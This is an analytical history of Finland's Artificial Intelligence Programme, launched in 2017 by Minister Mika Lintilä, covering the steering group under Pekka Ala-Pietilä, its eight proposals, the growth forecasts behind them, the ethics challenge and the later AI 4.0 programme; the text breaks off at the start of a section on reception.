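# Mika Lintilä and the 2017 launch of Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme

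## How the programme was set up in May 2017

Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme (*Tekoälyohjelma*, or the AI Programme) was a government effort to get Finnish companies and public services to use AI. It ran from May 2017 to the spring of 2019. Mika Lintilä, the Minister of Economic Affairs, started it when he appointed a steering group under Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of the phone maker Nokia. He asked how Finland could become the best country in the world at applying AI, which meant using it in firms and public services rather than inventing new AI methods. In October 2017 the steering group published eight key actions in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (the October 2017 report). It closed the programme with a final report in 2019.

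Lintilä, born in 1966, belongs to the Centre Party and has sat in Parliament since 1999, spending much of his time there on the Finance Committee. He became minister on 29 December 2016 in Juha Sipilä's centre-right government, less than five months before he started the AI Programme. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment handles enterprise and innovation policy, employment services and labour market rules. Two state bodies in its field are relevant to the programme: Tekes, the agency that funded innovation, and VTT, the applied research institute.

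### Why AI was on the agenda

Nokia had been the centre of Finnish high technology for two decades, and by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. DG Trésor's *Stratégie finlandaise en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), written by the economic service of the French embassy in Helsinki, attributes the authorities' interest in AI partly to a desire for new leading industries after Nokia lost market share. Computer Weekly's *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* describes the same motive as a hope for another company that could do for Finland what Nokia once did. Both are outsiders' interpretations, but Lintilä's choice of a Nokia veteran as chairman is consistent with them.

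The government also had its own reasons for starting the programme. Sipilä's government programme included a digitalisation objective, which a group led by Olli-Pekka Heinonen, head of the National Board of Education, monitored. Competitiveness was the government's main economic theme, and its 2016 pact with unions and employers had lengthened the working year by 24 hours without extra pay. AI could instead bring growth by raising output per hour.

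On 7 February 2017 Sipilä held a seminar on AI at the House of the Estates in Helsinki, where he said Finland needed a vision of becoming the world leader in AI. Lintilä, less than six weeks into his job, sat on the panel. Aalto University's *Finland wants to be world's number one in artificial intelligence* lists the other panellists, among them Nokia's chairman Risto Siilasmaa, Harri Valpola of the start-up Curious AI, Antti Palola of the union confederation STTK and Antti Rinne, leader of the Social Democrats, then in opposition. Samuel Kaski, a professor of machine learning at Aalto who also took part, reported that the participants wanted the government to act at once and make commitments lasting beyond its own term. In March, Aalto and the University of Helsinki decided to found a joint Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence.

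Sipilä's phrase did not specify what Finland should lead in. Heikki Ailisto and three colleagues proposed a narrower focus in *Tuottoa ja tehokkuutta Suomeen tekoälyllä* (2017) ("Returns and efficiency for Finland through AI"), a short VTT policy brief with contributions from more than 70 VTT experts. They estimated that Finland had less than half a percent of the world's resources for developing AI, and thought even these were scattered. They therefore recommended that the country concentrate on using AI where its industry was already strong, for example in process automation, ships and working machines, telecommunications, health care and forestry.

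They expected the automation of routine information work to have the largest effect in the coming years, and wrote that AI could already do 25 to 40 percent of work, depending on the sector. That range needs some caution, because Ailisto gives it as a forecast for about ten years ahead in VTT's English blog post about the brief, *Finland will be a winner in the Artificial Intelligence disruption*. He compared the change to the one in Finnish farming, where the share of people working in agriculture and forestry fell from roughly half to 2.5 percent over five decades while production rose. Most of those who left found better-paid work, some of them in Sweden.

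The brief has six recommendations:

- hold a public debate about the effects of AI on daily life and work;
- use AI in Finland's strong sectors;
- set ambitious targets for company-led projects and tie their funding to results;
- keep the ownership of successful AI companies in Finland;
- restrict trials no more than citizens' safety and rights require;
- teach people to go on learning.

Ailisto and his colleagues also asked who is responsible for the mistakes of a diagnostic program or a self-driving car, what happens if an algorithm learns bad practices from its examples, and whether states should ban autonomous weapons. They left these ethical questions to public debate. They thought "strong AI", by which they meant a machine with broad understanding and human-like consciousness, was still far off.

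It is hard to establish how far the brief shaped the minister's decision. The brief is dated only 2017, but it mentions Intel's purchase of the Israeli firm Mobileye, announced in March, so it dates from the spring at the earliest. Its connection with the steering group's work is easier to show. Kalle Kantola, a VTT research director who helped guide the brief, joined the group's secretariat, and VTT's managing director Antti Vasara joined the group itself. The October 2017 report also uses VTT's definition of AI almost word for word, saying that AI lets machines, software and services act sensibly for the task and situation at hand.

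*Digibarometri 2017* (Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö, Tekes, Teknologiateollisuus and Verkkoteollisuus, 2017), a yearly comparison of how countries use digital technology, gave a more detailed picture of Finnish AI. The transport and communications ministry, the innovation agency and two industry associations published it on 15 June 2017, four weeks after the appointment and too late to have prompted Lintilä's decision. But the four researchers at the economic research firm Etlatieto who wrote its main essay had done their counting that spring, so their numbers describe Finland around the time of his decision.

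They searched a company database that included firms' websites, job advertisements and annual reports, and found 358 companies that developed or used AI, about 0.2 percent of all firms with at least one employee. About 30 had an AI team of ten people or more. Of the 94 companies that answered a questionnaire, three quarters relied at least partly on an outside platform, most often one from Microsoft, IBM or Google. The researchers also counted 394 people working in Finland who had published at least one AI article in a peer-reviewed journal in 2015 or 2016. They concluded that Finland's lead in AI was sharp but narrow.

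They thought the hype was excessive, especially about speed, and expected an "AI hangover" within a year. They reproduced an estimate by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics that full use of AI could raise Finland's yearly growth up to 2035 from 2.1 to 4.1 percent, second only to the United States. But they had just called it hopeless to measure even the size of the AI market, and they remarked drily that the consultants had still tried to forecast AI's effects on society, which was harder. VTT's researchers, and later the steering group, cited the Accenture work with fewer reservations.

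In the Digibarometer, the Etlatieto researchers declined to discuss Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates's warnings about a future dominated by AI because they thought the warnings owed too much to films. They were concerned with machines that people would soon be using. A wrong inference in a self-driving car can kill, so they argued that Finland should work out which life-critical uses need public oversight before such uses spread. One option in the Digibarometer is to allow the sale of only those algorithms that have passed an audit. Where nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning, the Digibarometer suggests approval after staged trials, as with medicines and medical devices. Lintilä's instructions to the steering group, issued a month earlier, contained nothing of this kind.

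### The decision of 18 May 2017

Lintilä appointed Ala-Pietilä on 18 May 2017 to head a steering group that would prepare a proposal for the AI Programme. An appendix to the October 2017 report gives that date for the decision, though the preface puts the appointment at the end of May. The news was out by 26 May, the date of *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland's AI future* (Ahlgren, 2017), a notice of Kaski's membership.

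The decision's stated purpose was to make AI and robotics cornerstones of the success of Finnish companies. Its stated objective, for Finland to be the "best country in the world at applying artificial intelligence", was broader because it also covered public services. *Finland eyes AI for economic growth* (2017), a notice from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, presents the initiative as a way to keep a country competitive. According to Raskulla, in *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet*, the programme's motto was that AI is the new electricity.

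Between February and May, the aim narrowed from leading the world in AI to leading it in applying AI. This suited a country with some 400 researchers and a heavy dependence on American platforms. The new aim was also hard to test, because the appendix gives no measure of "best". The steering group expected ETLA (the economic research institute), Sitra (the state's innovation fund) and others to work on indicators later.

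Lintilä gave the group five tasks:

1. Describe the current state and the prospects of AI and robotics, in Finland and around the world.
2. Propose a target for the application of AI that Finland should pursue through cooperation between companies, research institutes, educational institutions and public organisations.
3. Propose the measures that would get Finland there, with special attention to innovation, to preparation for changes in working life, and to more education and retraining for people in the labour market.
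4. Draw up a model for carrying out the plan efficiently.
5. Propose a wider remit and membership for the group itself, so that it could develop long-term measures, analyse the broader social change that comes with digitalisation, and offer the government solutions.

Work and skills are the only social effects explicitly on the list. None of the tasks is specifically about ethics, safety or privacy. These could be covered under "broader social change", but the group's only immediate duty on that subject was to propose how it might address it later.

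The steering group condensed its assignment into four questions: how the public and private sectors can support companies that make AI-based innovations; how data-driven businesses can benefit from the public sector's data; how AI will affect individuals, work and society; and what the public sector must do. The third question is the broadest and was the least settled by October. The group would stay on to steer the programme until the end of the government's term, a mandate that the OECD also records in its catalogue of national AI policies.

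### Who did the work

Ala-Pietilä joined Nokia in 1984 and ran its mobile phone business from 1992 to 1998. He was president of Nokia from 1999 to 2005, according to Huhtamaki's *Pekka Ala-Pietilä* and SAP's *Dr. h.c. Pekka Ala-Pietilae*, biographies from two companies on whose boards he sat. Computer Weekly calls him a former president and CEO, but neither biography calls him chief executive, a title held by Jorma Ollila. Finland Abroad's *Changing the guard at Nokia* lists Ala-Pietilä among the four executives around Ollila in 1992 who were nicknamed the "dream team".

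After Nokia he co-founded Blyk, a mobile media company, and led it until 2011. He then chaired Solidium, which holds the Finnish state's shares in several listed companies, and by 2017 he chaired the packaging maker Huhtamäki and the media group Sanoma. He later chaired the European Commission's expert group on AI.

His deputy was Ilona Lundström, a senior official at the ministry. Of the eight ordinary members, five came from business:

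- Ilkka Kivimäki, an equity investor;
- Jyrki Nurmi, of the car manufacturer Valmet Automotive;
- Merja Fischer, of the financial services firm Staria;
- Jukka Ryhänen, who ran the Finnish arm of Combient, a network of large industrial companies;
- Sonja Ängeslevä, a product developer at the games-software company Unity Technologies.

Kaski and Vasara held the two research seats, and Taina Kulmala of the Prime Minister's Office held the remaining seat. The six-member secretariat consisted of three ministry officials (Tapio Virkkunen, Olli Koski and Lasse Laitinen), Kantola from VTT, Mika Klemettinen from Tekes and Aleksi Kopponen from the Ministry of Finance.

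Three sub-groups did much of the detailed preparation, though they started only about halfway through the period up to October. Mika Vehviläinen of Cargotec, which makes cargo-handling equipment, chaired the group on expertise and innovations. Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto chaired the group on data and the platform economy (business built on digital platforms that connect many users and suppliers and collect their data). Osmo Soininvaara, a former leader of the Green League, chaired the group on the transformation of society and work. His group was the largest, with 22 names, compared with 15 for Alkio's and 10 for Vehviläinen's. Heinonen's digitalisation group contributed the part on public administration.

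By October the steering group had met five times. According to the October 2017 report, 64 experts took part. Another 72 people attended an open workshop, and an online survey for the wider public received 46 answers before it closed on 22 September.

Established companies were the best represented. Six of the ten people on the steering group, including the chairman, came from business or investment, as did two of the three sub-group chairs. Small AI firms were less well represented, although nearly half the companies in Etlatieto's count had ten employees or fewer; Valpola of Curious AI sat in Alkio's sub-group. Organised labour had a place in Soininvaara's sub-group, whose members included Lauri Ihalainen, a former labour minister and former head of the union confederation SAK. Judging by their posts, no one on the steering group represented a trade union, a municipality, a hospital, a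 consumer organisation or the data protection authority, or worked in law or ethics. This membership suited a programme meant to help companies succeed, but was less suited to considering how AI would affect everyone else.

Kantola said in Computer Weekly that the goal was to get things moving and that he did not want to produce "some long, boring report". The group worked quickly, presenting its proposals at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki on 23 October 2017, a little over five months after Lintilä's decision.

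## The October 2017 report and its eight proposals

The steering group built the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's October 2017 report around a vision of Finland in five years' time. AI would be an active part of every Finn's daily life, and the country would use it "boldly in all areas of society", from health care to manufacturing, ethically and openly. Finland would also be safe and democratic and have the world's best services. The group explained why it thought Finland could achieve this and proposed eight key actions.

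### Why Finland should apply AI

Economies grow by adding capital or labour, or by getting more out of both. Ala-Pietilä's group expected little growth in capital or labour in Finland, with its small home market, so growth would have to come from technology. It estimated that up to two thirds of growth comes from using new technology. The group considered information and communication technology (ICT) the most important, and described AI as "like a turbocharger in an ICT engine".

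The group expected most AI innovation to happen abroad and wanted Finland to be good at taking advantage of it. The United States had attracted about 66 percent of the world's AI investment in 2016 and China 17 percent. In July 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook had digital platforms that gave them vast amounts of data, and Finland had almost no such companies.

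Finland had industries that could add AI to their products. Its makers of forestry, mining and cargo-handling machines were world leaders in their niches, and they had collected a lot of data through the services they sold with the machines. The group also counted on the country's health records, advanced electricity system, lenient rules for self-driving vehicles and well-educated population that liked technology. A machine builder with its own data could buy general AI tools from an American supplier and apply them to work the supplier knew little about.

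This strategy meant depending on the suppliers, as most companies that answered the Digibarometer questionnaire already did. Later developments support the group's view that Finland could hardly have competed as a platform builder. According to McKinsey's *Can Finland make it in time?*, competitive positions in AI and cloud services settled within three to five years, and the seven largest technology companies invested a combined $750 billion in 2025. If so, companies that apply AI also have few large suppliers to choose from.

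### The growth forecasts

The group's main evidence that Finland stood to gain was a ranking that placed it second only to the United States among 11 developed countries for AI's potential effect on growth. The October 2017 report also said that the growth of economic value in Finland could double by 2030. Both claims come from the 2016 study by Accenture and Frontier Economics that the Digibarometer had also used. That study, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, compared 12 countries, not 11, and dated the possible doubling to 2035, so the year 2030 is probably a slip. Sivonen's *Digital State-of-a-Nation* (2017), a Tekes presentation from ten days after the launch, and Business Finland's *Artificial Intelligence from Finland* (2021) also give 2035.

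The projected doubling is in Finland's annual growth rate, from 2.1 to 4.1 percent, not in its output. The country-by-country supplement to Accenture's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* puts Finnish output in 2035 at $288 billion without AI and $392 billion with it, a gain of 36 percent. Only Sweden gains more in proportion, so Finland comes second on this measure too, though behind a different country. Even so, if the higher growth rate lasted, the economy would double in about 17 years instead of 33.

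The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Purdy and Daugherty started from an earlier estimate of the share of work tasks that machines could take over, and assumed that half of this potential would be realised. They then adjusted the result for each country's "national absorptive capacity", an index of factors including digital infrastructure, regulation and investment in the digital economy. Because the ranking was partly based on Finland's good digital position, it is not independent proof of that position. They also assumed that employment would stay constant, so their model cannot show whether AI creates or destroys jobs.

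Most of the gain depends on Purdy and Daugherty's further assumption that AI is a new factor of production, a "capital-labor hybrid" that can do work itself. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes capital and labour more productive. For the United States, the usual treatment adds $897 billion to output in 2035, while theirs adds $8.3 trillion. In the Finnish figures, the usual treatment accounts for only $11 billion of the extra $104 billion, which would make output about 4 percent larger instead of 36 percent. The steering group's turbocharger metaphor fits the usual view, but the group took its growth forecast from Purdy and Daugherty, who thought that view missed most of AI's potential.

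The group's other forecast, from the consultancy McKinsey, described two scenarios. If Finland fell behind in AI and used it mainly to make existing activities more efficient, GDP would grow by 0.8 percent a year until 2030 and net employment would fall by 0.5 percent. If Finland adopted AI actively and used it to create new business, GDP per person would grow by 3 percent a year and net employment would be up to 5 percent higher. Compounded from 2017 to 2030, the first rate gives total growth of about 11 percent and the second about 47 percent.

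A gap of that size makes a strong case for action, but readers could not check it because the figures came from an unpublished Finnish appendix to a study of nine countries. One figure is for GDP and the other for GDP per person, so they are not strictly comparable, though the difference is probably small because Finland's population grows slowly. The scenarios also vary both how fast Finland adopts AI and what it uses AI for, so they do not show how much adoption would achieve by itself. This limitation matters because most of the eight actions are about adoption.

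McKinsey's later estimates for Finland are no more precise. Its *Generative AI holds huge economic potential for the global economy* estimates that generative AI would add roughly 0.2 to 0.7 percent a year to productivity, and all work automation 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

### The eight key actions

The steering group proposed that Finland should:

1. make companies more competitive through AI;
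2. use data in all sectors;
3. speed up and simplify the adoption of AI;
4. build up first-rate AI skills at home and bring in leading specialists;
5. decide and invest boldly;
6. offer better public services than any other country;
7. set up new forms of cooperation;
8. become a trendsetter in the age of AI.

The first action was meant to help companies at very different stages. For the most advanced, the group wanted "ecosystems", groups of companies and research organisations that share data and skills for a common aim, in fields such as energy, health care and transport. The group thought the state could support these but not create them by order. For beginners it listed smaller aids: innovation vouchers from Tekes to try out AI, a digital school for entrepreneurs, an online course from the University of Helsinki, and an AI Challenge Tour that would visit Finnish cities in 2018 with training,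 demonstrations and competitions.

The most detailed plan, under the third action, was for an AI accelerator. About 10 to 15 Finnish companies would supply money and anonymised data. Two or three universities or research institutes would bring expertise, and a neutral body such as CSC, a Finnish computing centre for science, would provide secure computing and storage. Smaller firms could then use the accelerator to develop their own products. The group reasoned that computing power and AI tools were already easy to get, but many companies had nobody who knew how to start. It planned to launch a pilot in early 2018. It also wanted "areas of free intelligence", where companies could quickly get permits for trials, but it did not say where these would be or which rules would be relaxed.

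The group wanted a legal framework that would guarantee access to data. It wrote that the framework must rest on the importance of data to business and "not on data protection first", and that the legislation should extend to the whole EU. This passage, the most contentious in the eight actions, is hard to reconcile with an earlier chapter of the report, where the group wrote, in connection with security, that the protection of individuals and their privacy must be guaranteed. The EU had already adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and would apply it from May 2018, so Finland had little freedom to put business first.

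By contrast, another proposal under the same action followed the MyData principle, which would let people decide who could use data about them. The group did not explain what should happen when a company needed data that a citizen did not want to share. It planned to test a data-provider service on sensitive health data around the turn of the year and aimed to set up a limited company under public coordination.

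The fourth action included an international centre of excellence for AI, with a virtual university inside it. The group argued that Finland had to produce world-class research, as part of an international network, as well as apply AI. It also proposed a Master of Artificial Intelligence degree, with modules that people could take while working. It had surveyed Finnish universities and vocational schools and found plenty of AI teaching for students of technology and mathematics, but too little in the fields that would apply AI. To attract foreign experts, the group wanted a recruitment campaign, enough international schools and day care, and jobs for the experts' partners.

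The group proposed the Aurora assistant for public services, which later grew into AuroraAI. Every public organisation would have a software assistant similar to Apple's Siri, and the assistants would work together so that a citizen could start with any of them at any hour. The group planned to start from a Finnish Immigration Service system that answered phone calls in all the languages its customers needed. The assistants could work together only if each term meant the same thing in every agency's data, so the group wanted a study of whether neural networks could match up the definitions, which officials did by hand.

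The seventh action was to create a team of top experts in AI and digitalisation that would work directly under the Prime Minister, with its own powers and resources, and push the ministries to change. The team would also have the right to apply a "no-legacy policy", which the group did not explain but which usually means replacing old IT systems instead of building on them. The eighth action was for Finland to try to influence the European Commission's work on AI while the rules and ethical codes were still being developed.

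The fifth action covered funding. The group asked for a permanent €100 million increase in innovation funding from 2019, for applying AI and for company-led ecosystems. It also asked for a permanent €100 million increase from 2020 as part of a reform of business subsidies, but did not make clear whether this was in addition to the first. It wanted innovation funding to return to 4 percent of GDP. For comparison, DG Trésor reports that Business Finland's budget included €160 million for AI from 2018 to 2021, an average of €40 million a year.

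The group gave no cost estimates for the other seven actions and did not rank them. It had complained that Finland spread its resources over small, separate projects without clear priorities, and it called for bold investment in "certain selected areas" without selecting any. The October 2017 report listed energy, health care, transport, forestry, security and robotics as fields where Finland could do well, but left the government to choose among them.

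### Work, ethics and security

The group had few recommendations ready on the labour market and none on ethics or security. It listed these subjects as follow-up questions after the eight actions and promised proposals on work and society for August 2018.

The group discussed work in the most detail. It did not expect jobs to disappear on a mass scale in the short term. It cited a McKinsey estimate that by 2030 machines could do more than 90 percent of the work in about a tenth of all work tasks. Unlike earlier automation, AI would also affect well-paid professionals such as doctors and lawyers, some of whom might have to accept lower pay. AI could make less educated workers more productive, and the group thought society might even become more equal.

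The group thought the outcome would depend on more than technology. Ethics, law, institutions, costs and the behaviour of organised groups all affect how a society uses a new technology, and the group gave the taxi drivers who opposed Uber as an example. But it warned that a small country could not restrict AI to protect particular companies or jobs without huge economic costs. That left education and social security as the main ways to help people adjust. Earnings-related unemployment insurance makes people more willing to join a risky new company but less willing to take a job with lower pay. The group mentioned a temporary adjustment allowance or a wage subsidy as alternatives for people moving to lower-paid work, but did not recommend either.

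On ethics, the group asked whether a machine can learn morals, which values should guide its decisions and which tasks suit machines, but left the answers to a public discussion and later reports. It also wrote of a "good artificial intelligence society" based on transparency, accountability and wide social benefit, and acknowledged that nobody had yet specified what these general principles meant in practice. Purdy and Daugherty, whose growth figures the group relied on, had been more definite, telling policymakers to ensure that AI had a code of ethics, and to identify the groups at high risk of losing their jobs and plan for their return to the economy.

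The group's question about security was partly about ownership, namely whether many small companies would build AI on open platforms or a few monopolies would dominate. This was awkward for a strategy that relied on foreign platforms, and the group left it for later. The group also saw security as a market, and thought Finland could become known for AI in defence because it was a European country outside military alliances.

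The group mentioned more dramatic risks only in an appendix on the definition of AI. It described general AI as a human-like system that could perform many different tasks, and judged it a long way off, much as VTT's researchers had that year. It pointed out that a program that translated well could not also drive a car. It advised readers to "be critical of the more fantastical future visions and threat scenarios", but did not name any or discuss the arguments for them. AI has since become far more general. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about medicine or law.

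## What Lintilä said about AI as minister

The steering group produced the October 2017 report. Lintilä gave his own views on AI in a magazine article, a column, a speech to the telecommunications industry and several comments to the press. Most of them are about economic growth and Europe's place between the United States and China.

### Leading in the application of AI

In an article from about 2018, Computer Weekly quotes Lintilä as wanting Finland to become "a leader in applying artificial intelligence and robotics" to benefit society and business. He expected the states and municipalities best able to apply AI to be the most successful in the future. He also thought that within five years AI could change people's lives "more than any other invention".

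History gives some support to Lintilä's claim about successful states. Many countries grew rich by using electricity without having invented the generator, and the AI Programme's motto compared AI to electricity. His five-year forecast was too early. The five years ended around 2023, only months after ChatGPT brought generative AI to the general public, and in 2020 his ministry still listed low digital investment among Finland's problems.

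In his May 2017 decision, Lintilä wrote of making Finland the best country in the world at applying AI. He put the ambition less strongly in Bedhall's *Finland Aims to Become a Leader in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Finland Today after the October 2017 report, where he wants Finland to be "one of the best countries in the world" at it. He added that the country would have to decide consciously to use AI and then carry out its decisions efficiently.

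In a speech at the FiCom Forum, a telecommunications event in Helsinki, in 2018 or later, Lintilä explained why he limited the ambition to applying AI. According to ETN's *Kiina menee tekoälyssä USA:n ohi* ("China is overtaking the US in AI"), he said that no EU country had the resources to lead AI development, so Finland had to apply it. He thought China would soon pass the United States, and called the Americans "very arrogant" about warnings of heavy Chinese investment. Finadium's *Politico*, a summary of a Politico article on Finland's AI course for the public, also attributes to him the aim of finding a niche in practical applications.

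To lead in application, a country has to get ordinary companies and public offices to use AI. They need usable data, permission to run trials and staff who understand the tools. Lintilä was most specific about staff. He told the FiCom audience that Finland would have to retrain a million people over ten years, or two whole age groups every year. A million people is almost a fifth of the population.

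He also told them that Finland had no alternative. If it resisted AI, he said, employment would fall by half a percent by 2030, whereas speeding AI up would raise GDP by 3 percent and employment by 5 percent. These figures evidently come from the scenarios in McKinsey's October 2017 report, but either his speech or ETN's account of it changed them. McKinsey's 3 percent was a yearly rate and its 5 percent an upper limit. More importantly, its worse scenario involved using AI mainly for efficiency, not resisting it. A country that adopted AI eagerly but used it only to cut costs could therefore still miss much of the gain.

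Researchers at VTT, who in 2017 had advised Finland to concentrate on using AI, later made a similar point about generative AI. In VTT's *The only way that AI can provide a new source of wealth*, they argue that small efficiency gains give a company no lasting advantage, because foreign competitors can buy the same tools and get the same result. They also expect greater efficiency to reduce the number of jobs unless new kinds of work appear.

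Lintilä's aim also left out inventing new methods and owning the computing capacity and platforms on which AI runs. Sitra's *Finland can capture a significant share of AI-driven growth* (2026) puts Finnish businesses among the EU's leaders in adopting AI, but finds that this has not yet brought enough economic growth. Sitra argues that adoption is not enough while others control the computing capacity and data management. If Sitra is right, Finland has come fairly close to what Lintilä wanted without getting the growth he expected.

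Lintilä had seen part of this problem himself. In early 2018 he wrote a column from an EU ministers' meeting in Sofia, Finland Abroad's *European industry needs a fast shift to digital*. He argued that the EU should make sure value was created in Europe, and that AI could fulfil its growth potential only if European companies succeeded in the global platform economy. He wanted EU research money to go to ambitious and risky projects, and a framework that would let data move between countries and systems. "Global competition on AI-supremacy is on!" he added. Finland was too small to build its own platforms, so this part of the task fell to the EU.

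### Industry, resources and work

Lintilä's fullest statement on AI is *Artificial intelligence will enable a smarter and cleaner Europe*, an article he wrote for the magazine The European Files. It dates from between May and September 2017, when the steering group was preparing its proposals. He named digitalisation and the circular economy, in which materials stay in use instead of becoming waste, as key drivers of growth, and expected AI to help with both.

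Lintilä said AI would support decisions in manufacturing, which would save raw materials and energy. He called this efficiency a cornerstone of climate and energy policy. He expected an even bigger effect on services, where AI would automate clearly defined tasks in back offices and in dealings with customers. AI would also help companies create cleaner businesses in transport and energy, and help the public sector save money and serve citizens better.

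Lintilä's argument shows why a minister of economic affairs would find AI attractive, but not how much AI would help the climate. He gave no example of a factory that had saved energy with AI and no estimate of the possible savings, and he did not mention the electricity AI itself uses. Better efficiency can also make a product cheaper and so increase demand for it, which would cancel some of the saving.

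He was more careful about work. He wrote that AI could already automate 25 to 40 percent of existing tasks, "not jobs". The range matches the one in VTT's policy brief and should be read with the same caution. He asked how AI would change the amount and content of work, what retraining people would need and what AI would mean for welfare systems. He left the answers to the steering group, whose first proposals he expected by the end of September. The proposals came on 23 October but gave no firm answers.

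Lintilä also asked how the EU could speed up the good effects of AI and minimise the bad ones. He proposed a fuller understanding of AI, a common vision, and "forward-looking legislation and funding instruments" that would allow the innovative use of data, AI and platforms. These proposals were mostly ways to speed up the good effects, and he did not name a use of AI that the law should forbid or restrict.

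### Ethics and regulation

Lintilä usually mentioned competitiveness when he spoke about rules. In the Sofia column he warned that legislation should not burden creating and using future innovations, because nobody could know what technology would come next. That uncertainty is a reason to avoid detailed rules that soon go out of date, and it can also be a reason for caution, though he did not use it that way.

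By 2020 the European Commission was preparing rules for AI, and Lintilä put more weight on responsibility. On 22 June that year he was due to represent Finland at a video meeting of D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries. He says in The Nomad Today's *Digitally advanced EU states to discuss use of artificial intelligence* (2020) that international competition requires "a responsible environment" for people-oriented innovation and investment. The declaration by D9+ (2020) from the same day called a trustworthy and responsible European approach essential for the EU to lead in AI. Finland also joined a position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, subtitled "two sides of the same coin".

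The AI Programme had already tried this approach with its ethics challenge to companies, which began in October 2018. In the final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2019), the steering group credits the challenge to its ethics sub-group, not to Lintilä. Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot chaired the sub-group. Its members thought the international debate had set ethics against innovation, and they wanted every company that developed or used AI in Finland to take up the subject. They also expected ethics to help growth, because companies invest more readily when they know the rules.

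Companies that accepted the voluntary challenge agreed to write their own ethical principles for using AI, and the sub-group published materials to help them. The software company Digia wrote four principles, on openness and responsibility, transparency, assessing impacts, and privacy. It promised, for example, to describe with its customers what an algorithm was for and what data it collected, and to help them trace the reasons for a decision. On privacy, it promised to follow the law, its own data protection principles and those of its customers. Because each organisation wrote its own principles, outsiders had no common standard for comparing them.

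By 11 March 2019 the list of participants had 67 names, a modest number compared with the 358 companies in Etlatieto's 2017 count. Some of the 67 were public bodies rather than companies, including the tax administration, the social insurance institution Kela and the City of Espoo. Five members of the sub-group, including Haataja, worked for organisations on the list.

A little over three months after the launch, the organisers asked the companies what had changed. Every company that replied had begun to write principles, and many also planned to apply them abroad. The steering group did not report how many had replied, and companies that had made progress were probably the most likely to answer. The companies had already agreed to write principles, so the survey shows little about whether any of them built or used AI differently.

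Lintilä's closest connection with binding regulation is a covering letter he signed to Parliament, dated 27 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle komission ehdotuksesta Euroopan parlamentin ja neuvoston asetukseksi tekoälyn harmonisoiduksi* (2021) consists of this short letter and a long memorandum by his ministry. The letter forwards the proposal, as the constitution requires, and contains no opinion of his. In the memorandum, officials wrote that Finland was promoting an ethically, economically and socially sustainable framework for regulating AI, in line with the programme of Sanna Marin's government.

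They also explained the Commission's plan to sort AI systems by intended use. The Act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. A person overseeing a high-risk system would have to be able to stop it safely and immediately. Most other uses would not face these requirements.

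Lintilä made all of these statements before he left office in June 2023. In them, he did not mention a loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe caused by it, and he did not call in his own words for binding limits on AI. The statements show which subjects he chose to raise as minister, but they are weak evidence of his private views on such risks because they are short and he made most of them to business audiences or before EU meetings on competitiveness.

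### AI 4.0

Lintilä started a second national programme, AI 4.0, in November 2020. He appointed a steering group under Jussi Herlin of the lift maker Kone, with Ilona Lundström again as deputy. The ten other members included people from the forestry company Stora Enso, the retailer Kesko, the quantum computer maker IQM and two universities. Their appointments ran from 13 November until the end of the government's term.

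*Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelman ohjausryhmän asettaminen* (2020), the decision by Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment to appoint a steering group for AI 4.0, presents the programme as part of the recovery from the COVID-19 crisis. It lists three Finnish weaknesses: fairly low digital investment, small and medium-sized companies that were slow to find new ways of creating value, and a lack of strategic leadership in the "fourth industrial revolution", the spread of digital technology through production and services. AI was now one of several technologies, alongside robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and virtual reality.

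Lintilä gave Herlin's group four tasks: describe the current situation, propose a target, propose measures and plan how to carry them out. These tasks closely follow the first four he had given Ala-Pietilä's group in 2017. Herlin's group had no equivalent of the fifth task, on the broader social change that comes with digitalisation.

The priorities had also changed. Lintilä now asked for special attention to smaller companies, digital investments that supported sustainability, and European cooperation on strategic capabilities. Innovation, working life, the retraining of a million people, and the public services that had been prominent in 2017 were no longer main concerns. The new European aim was to help make the EU less dependent on others for digital technology, a problem that the 2017 strategy had largely accepted.

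The group narrowed its work further to manufacturing. In its first interim report, the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0* (2021), the group described its task as adding detail to the earlier programme's recommendations, most of which it considered still relevant. Its slogan was to make Finland a winner in the "twin transition", meaning the simultaneous digital and green transitions. Lintilä had written something similar in The European Files, where he expected AI to make industry more competitive and less wasteful. The group hoped Finnish industry would be clean, efficient and digital by 2030.

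Five sub-groups worked on technological leadership, the green transition, smaller companies, the EU, and clearer communication about technology. According to the ministry's activity report on the programme, *Toimintakertomus Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2023), they produced 86 proposals by December 2021 and condensed them for a final report in October 2022. In spring 2023 the programme ran a campaign for smaller companies, based on four short videos in which manufacturers described how they had benefited from digital technology.

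The group discussed its own work at its last meeting, on 3 February 2023, as recorded in the ministry's minutes, *Tekoäly 4.0. –ohjelman ohjausryhmä* (2023). Members thought they had done strategy work and had not really run a programme. The word "programme" had led people outside the government to expect concrete things such as a budget. The appointment decision had come half a year late, which made the work more strategic than planned, and remote meetings had made it hard to work as a team.

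Some members found the group's term too long and wanted more concrete results, while others thought the group had needed the time to reach a common understanding. Members were happier with the sub-groups and the secretariat, and concluded that their message had reached people outside the group. Few had found time to fill in the feedback survey before the meeting, so these opinions come mainly from those who spoke. The group hoped to use its final report to persuade the next government to start a growth programme for the data economy.

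## How the programme was received and what came of it

### First responses

The public first responded through the steering group's online survey, where people described their hopes and fears about jobs, foreign technology companies and data. The survey was open and drew only 46 answers, so it cannot show what Finns in general thought.

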